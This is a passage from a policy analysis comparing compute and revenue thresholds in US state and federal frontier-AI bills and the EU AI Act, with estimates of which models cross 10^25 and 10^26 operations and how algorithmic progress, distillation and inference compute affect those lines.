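| Yearly revenue and AI spending | California SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
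| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million and $5 billion | Basic duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $30 million and $500 million | Basic duties | No duties | Framework and compliance audit |
| $600 million and $200 million | Framework | Framework and licensed verifier | Basic duties |
| $1.2 billion and $4 billion | Framework | Framework and licensed verifier | Framework and compliance audit |
| $3 billion and $4 billion | Framework | Framework and licensed verifier | Framework, compliance audit and licensed verifier |

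The first company is the most worrying. It spends $15 billion on AI in three years but sells almost nothing, perhaps because investors are paying it to build something much more powerful before it releases a product. Under the FRONTIER Act, it has too little revenue even for the middle tier. If it uses its models only internally, it never has to publish a transparency report, and it doesn't have to send the government regular summaries of the risks. It must report critical safety incidents, but those reports come only after something has gone wrong.

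The third company could be an established software firm that trained one large model fairly cheaply. Its revenue is many times the middle tier's threshold, but it spends too little to meet the spending test. Whether exempting it from a framework is a mistake depends on how dangerous its model is, and its budget is only a rough guide to that.

The fourth company shows the direct effect of moving the licensed verifier requirement up a tier. It spends enough to count as very large, but its revenue of $3.6 billion over three years is too low. The revenue test determines whether a lab like this, which spends far more than it earns, counts as very large, while the spending test will usually determine it for a company with a large business outside AI.

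Of the five real companies on Hendrix's list, Google and Meta pass the revenue test on advertising alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly pass it too. Whether xAI passes may depend on which of Elon Musk's other companies count as affiliates. The change therefore probably exempts few, if any, of today's leaders. It matters more for companies that can afford to train a frontier model but have less revenue than the leaders.

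The three-year revenue test also delays coverage of fast-growing developers. Suppose a developer's revenue is $500 million in its first year, $1 billion in its second, $2 billion in its third and $4 billion in its fourth. Its three-year total is $3.5 billion at the end of the third year and passes $5 billion about halfway through the fourth. The bill measures the total on the first day of each month, so the developer becomes "very large" on 1 July, instead of the following January as under a calendar-year test like California's. By July it has been earning at a rate of $4 billion a year for six months, and it has another 90 days to hire a verifier.

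The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error that could matter more than any of the details above. It covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it would include a parent that owned a lab through a holding company but not one that owned the lab directly. A court might well read it to cover both, but a lab with a rich parent and few sales of its own could argue that it falls outside the top tier.

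### Thresholds that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold and all the financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to decide at least every two years whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

This is in tension with the criteria in the same clause. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold to include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If better algorithms let developers match 2026 models trained with 10^26 operations using 3 × 10^25 operations a few years later, the criteria would support a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one.

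LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's expert working group in 2025 that a threshold could miss dangerous models, include harmless ones, or both. A power to raise thresholds can be used to exempt the harmless models, but not to cover the dangerous ones that were missed.

Legislators might still have good reasons for the restriction. Lowering a threshold exposes new companies to fines, and it is reasonable to want Congress to vote on that, whereas raising one only relieves companies of duties. The bill also does not index its dollar figures to inflation, so coverage would gradually expand if nobody could raise them. These reasons support more caution about lowering a threshold than about raising one, but they do not explain why the bill omits even a duty to recommend a lower threshold to Congress. The June draft's yearly recommendations on definitions could have included such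 a recommendation.

### What preemption does to the gaps

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban reaches laws already in force. But the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its intended targets.

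The bill imposes duties only on developers above 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause exempts far more companies from state duties, including those too small for the federal ones. The bill defines an artificial intelligence developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from those that only deploy one, with no minimum for compute, revenue or spending.

Under the state laws, the software firm with $600 million in revenue and $200 million in AI spending must by 2028 publish a framework, provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use and, in Illinois, undergo a yearly independent audit. If the FRONTIER Act replaced those laws, the firm would have to provide transparency reports and incident reports, but not a framework. The framework requirement would disappear because two definitions do not match, even though no legislator would have voted to repeal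 it for companies like this one.

Nothing would change at first for a developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, since the state laws do not cover it either. But California could no longer respond to a dangerous model of that size by lowering its threshold for frameworks and incident reports, and New York could not bring back similar duties for distilled models. The states would keep their general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and power over government purchasing. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the three areas concern what developers disclose or submit to, not how they treat their employees.

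The June draft would have preempted a broader set of state laws, covering any that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired then too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions an expiry date only for the preemption, and the sponsors' own account is probably more reliable. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no expiry date, so states could not fill a gap in the Act's coverage until Congress changed the law, rather than after three years as under the June draft.

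Defenders of the bill can reply that targeting requires this. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and spares startups. If Congress has decided that small developers should not have to write a framework, states could undo that decision by setting their own thresholds. This is a fair argument for some preemption, but it is much weaker where Congress has not considered a type of developer, and weaker still when the agency in charge cannot lower the thresholds after discovering a mistake.

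### Anthropic's proposals and the startup objection

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposes a different financial test. It would cover developers of very large models if they either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending for its upper tiers, so a lab with $10 million in revenue and $5 billion in spending falls into its lowest tier, but Anthropic's test would include that lab.

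In October, a draft of the AEGIS Act, a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, leaked to Politico. Its compute threshold is reportedly 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the states'. If so, the draft starts from a larger group of models than the FRONTIER Act does.

The obvious objection to such a low threshold is that it would cover startups. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a broader charge in August, before the leak. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes his claim that Anthropic is pursuing "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow and that would eliminate competing startups.

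The objection is a good one against a compute threshold alone, but adding the financial test in Anthropic's June framework answers it for nearly every company that people ordinarily call a startup. At the same $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which plenty of startups can raise. If a company must also meet the financial test, one that spends $14 million a year on research would have to increase its budget about seventyfold, or sell more than $500 million of AI products, before the law applied to it.

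Exempting thousands of small firms does not quite answer Sacks's charge about competition. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones might, because building a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. Those few companies are the most likely to challenge Anthropic, and the exemption does not help them. How much the rules would hold them back depends on the cost. If a company with a research budget of $1 billion employed 50 people on compliance at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million, or 2 percent of that budget. That would be annoying but would hardly keep a serious competitor out. Licensing delays or an order blocking a release could cost far more.

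The answer also depends on how the final bill uses the financial test. If the AEGIS Act applied that test only to the heaviest duties, as California does, a startup with a $14 million model would still have to file reports, and Sacks's argument would be stronger.

The draft's duties are weaker than its reported threshold might suggest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and it could never set standards for evaluators or for safety. The draft would preempt much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Covering more models would not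 make up for these weaknesses if the additional models carried little risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, loss of containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the preemption language.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals was law when the November elections changed control of Congress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the June draft's drafters divided it up, and that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action. On 17 September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces could be combined into one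 bill in time for a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the committee that holds the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, John Thune and Ted Cruz, who are behind a separate draft with Amy Klobuchar, will be in the minority, so that draft's future is uncertain. The AEGIS Act was still a circulating draft when it leaked, and Anthropic had promised changes to it.

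Trahan is meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. The software firm with $600 million in revenue would then probably keep its duties under the state laws, because they require more of it than the federal bill does.

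But the change would leave courts with an awkward comparison. Suppose a state required only a short transparency report from every developer above 10^25 operations. Its duties would be lighter than the federal ones, but it would cover companies that the federal law did not. If "less stringent" referred only to duties, the state law would be preempted, and developers between 10^25 and 10^26 would have no duties. To avoid that result, the bill would have to require a separate comparison for each developer.

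## How many models lie above 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American states', and most of the largest models with outside compute estimates fall between the two. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, from GPT-4 in 2023 to models of mid-2025. It gives estimates for 25 of them, and only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26).

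The 33 models come from twelve developers, including Huawei, Saudi Aramco and the French company Mistral, so a count of models overstates how many companies a law covers. Under the state laws, a large developer with five models above the threshold must write one safety framework, but it must also produce a transparency report for each model it releases.

The list is also out of date and incomplete. In November 2026 its newest entries were models from mid-2025. It omits models that companies have kept secret, and it counts all variants of one base model as a single model. Epoch names another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 operations, but it cannot rule out that they are above it.

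### How outsiders estimate compute

Developers seldom publish their training compute. If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training text, the multiplication in the first section gives a fairly good estimate. If it discloses its hardware instead, an analyst can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest the same two methods to companies. In one of their examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

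When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the unknown model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all the tests. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

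The method does not work for reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. The list still includes OpenAI's o1 and o3, though without a figure, because OpenAI has the hardware for such runs and probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Cost disclosures can also leave a wide range. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch infers between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

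The European Commission gets better information than the public. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and must give its own estimate to two significant figures. That estimate may still be off by 30 percent, so a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith, and therefore doesn't notify the Commission, may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Such close calls are fairly common, with six models on Epoch's list estimated at between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25.

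### Does any model exceed California's threshold?

Grok 3 passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in February 2025. Epoch rates its estimate of Grok 3's training compute as high-precision, because it could draw on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. The estimate would have to be 4.6 times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to say that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that current training runs are several orders of magnitude below it. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, was already within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023.

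Brookings also reports that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That number may be about right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about models, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above the threshold.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, are more accurate. They cite outside estimates that only a few models exceed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and they expect other major labs to cross that threshold soon. On Epoch's list, only Grok 3 is clearly above it. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be above or below the threshold.

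OpenAI's most likely candidate at the time was GPT-4.5. Epoch's estimate for it is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26, but an error of average size could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, its main training run. At $2 per chip-hour, and with the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047, that would also buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI may have paid a different price, so this supports but doesn't prove the claim that GPT-4.5 was above 10^26.

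GPT-5 is less likely than GPT-4.5 to have passed 10^26 operations. In the same article, Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI took a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was therefore almost certainly below 10^26 if GPT-4.5 was. If GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 would have passed 10^26 only if it used at least 70 percent as much compute as GPT-4.5.

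SB 53 still covers a company whose newest model falls below the threshold, because it applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. If GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, OpenAI remains a frontier developer whatever it trains next. The whistleblower protections would continue to apply, but the company would not have to publish a transparency report for a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if it was the most capable model the company had ever made.

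Epoch expected this dip in compute to be brief because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Labs would then have to increase total training compute to make further progress. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### What counts toward the total

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on which compute the law counts. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. This would have made little difference when developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would have reached only 6.06 × 10^25 in total. If post-training grows to match pre-training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and SB 53 covers the model, whereas a law with the same threshold that counted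 only the original training run would not.

The European Commission goes into more detail about what belongs in the total for the 10^25 threshold.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, and later training by the same company | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the company discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into the new one | Yes |
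| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

The rules on synthetic data, meaning training data produced by an AI model, can matter a great deal. Suppose a company uses a model with one trillion parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on that text. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Writing the text therefore uses 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 operations, while training the small model uses only 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^24.

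If the company keeps the text private, the small model's total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. If it publishes the text, the same model's total falls to 1.5 × 10^24. The Commission leaves out public data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from everything else on the internet. This makes sense for a company that collects other people's synthetic text by accident, but not for one that generated the text itself, and the exemption as written seems to cover both.

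The state laws do not mention synthetic data. A regulator might argue that producing it is part of training, and a developer might reply that the statute lists only the original run and later modifications. Epoch raises the same problem for GPT-5. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should also count, though the EU says it should not.

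Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on duties for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. For Grok 3 it would be about 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the state laws' threshold for an entirely new model and about five times SB 1047's fixed cutoff for fine-tuned models.

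A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model the size of Grok 3, that is 46 times lower than the cutoff the company would face if it knew the original figure. A company can therefore take on duties because the original developer did not disclose its compute. For now this affects few companies. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

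### Forecasts to 2030

For later years, the most detailed projection comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch first projected each year's largest training run from trends in investment, hardware and training time. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they were between 2010 and 2024, with some adjustment for how many are close to the largest. Finally, it drew simulated models from this distribution and counted those above each threshold.

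| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop spending more. The aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch's list of known models ends too early to show which scenario has come closest.

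These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records, have many users or cost a lot to train. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones do not. At the time of the projection, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. By 2030 a model trained with 10^26 operations will probably be ordinary, so the true number above that threshold could be considerably higher than 235. The counts also depend on the assumed spread of models, and basing it on a different historical year can change them by up to a factor of two.

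### What a tenfold rise would do

If legislators raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model had just reached the old threshold would not be covered until its largest model used ten times as much compute. If that compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is log 10 / log g years.

| Growth in the developer's compute | Basis for the figure | Delay |
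| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold a year | Growth of the largest training runs | 1.4 years |
| 4-fold a year | A thousandfold increase in five years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold a year | Illustration | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold a year | Illustration | 3.3 years |
| 1.55-fold a year | A threefold increase in two and a half years | 5.2 years |
| None | Illustration | Permanent |

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's article on GPT-5. The fourfold rate follows from the projection in Epoch's *AI in 2030* that the largest models of 2030 will use a thousand times as much compute as the largest of 2025.

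The slow rate, 1.55 times a year, describes some of the best models in the world. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, and the models with the most compute were often not the most capable. A leading developer that increased its training compute at that rate from 10^26 operations in January 2027 would not reach 10^27 until the spring of 2032, whereas one with fivefold annual growth would get there by about June 2028. The 1.4-year figure is therefore a good estimate for developers that keep up with the largest runs, but much too short for those that find other ways to improve their models.

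The formula also applies only to developers. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations stays at that total unless someone trains it further, so raising the threshold to 10^27 would usually exempt it permanently. Its developer might be covered again in a year, but would then have duties only for its newer and larger models.

Raising the threshold does little to limit the number of covered models in the long run. In Epoch's median projection, models above 10^27 operations appear about a year after those above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030. A legislature that wanted to keep the number of covered models small would have to raise the threshold every year or two.

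The EU has already raised the compute figure in its definition of a general-purpose model tenfold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines use 10^23. The Commission explained that the models below 10^23 among its original examples were research projects by universities and nonprofits, which were not typical of what the AI Act was meant to cover. All eight example models in the final guidelines exceed the draft figure, and seven exceed the final one. The change did not affect the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The 10^23 figure is only indicative, so a model trained with less compute can still count as general-purpose if it is capable enough.

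### Is a list of hundreds too long?

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a few models will cover more than 200 by 2030. She calls this a compliance tax on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk, and argues that it blurs the difference between frontier models and ordinary capable ones.

Europe has had the same argument about its lower threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, and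 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The objection is weaker for the state laws than the totals suggest, because most of the compliance cost comes from duties that each developer performs once or once a year, and 235 models might belong to 20 or 30 companies. Because of the revenue test, some of those companies would owe only the basic duties. Epoch recommends forecasting the number of developers separately, since its projection covers only models.

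A long list of covered models is a mistake only if the models at the bottom are safe. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026, it will still be able to in 2030, even if 200 newer models are better at it. Removing it from the list would be justified only if the world had become harder to harm in the meantime, perhaps because vaccines or computer security had improved. That may happen for some risks, but a model's fall in the rankings is not evidence that it has.

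Maldonado proposes a definition that moves with the frontier and depends on dangerous capabilities. A simpler version would use compute alone. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. A bill could also cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In Epoch's median scenario, that rule would cover about 11 of the models released in 2030.

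A relative threshold could cover more models than the present threshold of 10^26 operations, or fewer, depending on the size of the largest training run. In mid-2025 the largest model was Grok 3, and a tenth of its training compute was 4.6 × 10^25 operations. Six of the figures on Epoch's list exceed that, compared with two above 10^26. If the largest run in 2030 used a thousand times as much compute as Grok 3, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^28. A model trained with 10^28 operations, a hundred times the current state threshold, would then be exempt.

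Relative thresholds are also hard to comply with. A developer knows its own compute but has to guess its rivals', and outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. A developer's status could also change because of something another company did. If xAI trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would immediately rise tenfold, and some of xAI's competitors would no longer have duties for the models they were about to release. A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing a new threshold each January, but it would need confidential compute figures from every large developer, and the state laws do not require developers to provide them.

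The EU sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, but a company whose model exceeds it can seek an exemption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The company can use test results and details of how it trained the model as evidence, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while it waits for a decision. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways to manage a risk that still exists. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

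This procedure addresses much of the over-inclusion objection without raising the threshold for everyone, and the Commission can also update the threshold. But it takes staff time for each model, and it has the same weakness as other relative tests. The Commission expects the standard for the "most advanced" models to rise over time, so a company could get an exemption for a model that would have counted as a systemic risk two years earlier.

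## How capable models below the compute lines are

The closer the models below a compute threshold come to the capability of those above it, the more risk the threshold leaves out. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as an initial filter that helps regulators find the general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. The same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be written into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

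Heim and Koessler's argument works best for a low threshold. Reviewers can clear a harmless model that a filter flags, but they never examine a dangerous one that it misses. The EU's rule has a lower threshold and allows case-by-case decisions, so it is closer to a filter than the American state laws are.

A low threshold does little harm if the duties are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that when a law only requires developers to register a model, covering the wrong one just creates some unnecessary paperwork. The harms and benefits of a rule that stops companies from deploying models need to be weighed much more carefully. By that reasoning, California could have required incident reports from every developer above 10^25 operations and kept the heavier duties for fewer companies.

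### Compute and test scores

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models from 2023, those trained with more compute scored much higher. Meta's Llama 2 13B used 1.6 × 10^23 operations and scores 105, Llama 2 70B used 8.1 × 10^23 and scores 113, and GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 and scores 126. The pattern is much weaker among five models released within a month of each other in the summer of 2025.

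| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |

Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored less than two points higher, well within the margin of error. A filter at 10^26 would have caught Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, the highest-scoring of the five models, while a filter at 10^25 would have caught both. Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if Grok 4 used only a fifth of the estimate, it still used about 20 times as much as Qwen3.

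These scores support Hooker's criticism of a threshold as high as 10^26. They weaken Heim and Koessler's argument less, because a filter only has to separate models that might be dangerous from the thousands that clearly are not.

### Better algorithms

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of just under three each year, with a margin of error from a little under two to a little over five. A later Epoch estimate is a factor of about six a year, also with a wide margin of error.

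If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 about a month later. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the capability will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and drop below that threshold after 15 months. If the slower rate has held since the 10^26 figure first appeared in October 2023, a developer in October 2026 needed 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match what took 10^26 three years earlier. Several Chinese developers have trained models with more compute than that.

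Moonshot AI's own figures are in line with the slower rate. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, gets about 2.5 times as much out of each operation as Kimi K2 did a year earlier. This is modest support at best, because it is a developer's claim about its own product.

Estimates of catch-up, the rate at which later developers cut the compute needed for something a leading model can already do, tend to be higher. Later developers know that it can be done, and they can often learn from the leader's outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and scores 142 on Epoch's index. Five months later, Qwen3 scored higher with a seventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by seven points after 21 months with 6.4 times less compute. That is a 2.9-fold reduction per year, and the rate for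 merely equalling GPT-4 must have been faster.

Such pairs are easy to find and misuse, because choosing different models can give almost any rate. They also reflect distillation, better data and longer reasoning as well as better algorithms. This may not matter much to a legislature, since the law doesn't cover a dangerous model below the threshold, however its developer built it.

### Distillation

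A developer can also fine-tune a model that someone else has published, instead of distilling a stronger one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning such a model usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

Developers also distill their own models. To build DeepSeek V4, the company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A company distilling a rival's model usually has less to work with, because it sees only the text the model writes. It is hard to measure how much ability passes between companies this way, because few disclose whose outputs they trained on.

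Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 was much further behind at attacking software, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the larger gap. If so, distillation weakens a compute threshold less than general test scores imply, at least for the danger of cyberattacks. But this explanation is a guess, and K3's developers may just have worked less on hacking.

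New York's RAISE Act briefly had a clause on distilled models, and none of the three state laws has one now.

### More computation when the model answers

A model can also use extra compute after training, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a task, and training-compute thresholds do not count this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, which would undermine the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

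A study by Lyptus Research measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. The study also found that the task length models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Allowing five times as many tokens therefore increased the task length by about as much as ten months of model progress.

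*Inference Scaling* notes that returns from extra compute at answer time eventually level off unless researchers find better ways to use it. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. The owner of a stronger model can also use more compute at answer time, so the gap between the two models won't necessarily close.

Adding answer-time compute to the legal threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how each user ran the model. A developer could not know before release whether someone would run it for a week on one problem. Testing models with a lot of answer-time compute seems more promising, although someone has to decide which models to test.

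### Which models are below the lines

Most recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a "mixture of experts" design that uses only some of their parameters on each token. The rule of thumb for training compute still works if you count only these active parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch's estimate.

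| Model | Training compute | EU threshold, 10^25 | State threshold, 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training | Too close to call | Below |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Unclear | Almost certainly below |
| Kimi K3 | About 2 × 10^25 with as much text as V4-Pro | Probably above | Almost certainly below |
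| Mistral Large 4 | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

Before post-training, V4-Pro's training compute was only 3 percent below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's later training of the final model counts toward the EU total and may well have pushed it over the threshold. The compute used to train the specialist models might not count, because they are parent models in a distillation.

Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its pre-training would pass 10^25 operations with about 16 trillion tokens of text, only slightly more than the 15.5 trillion its predecessor used, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). To reach 10^26, it would have needed around 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

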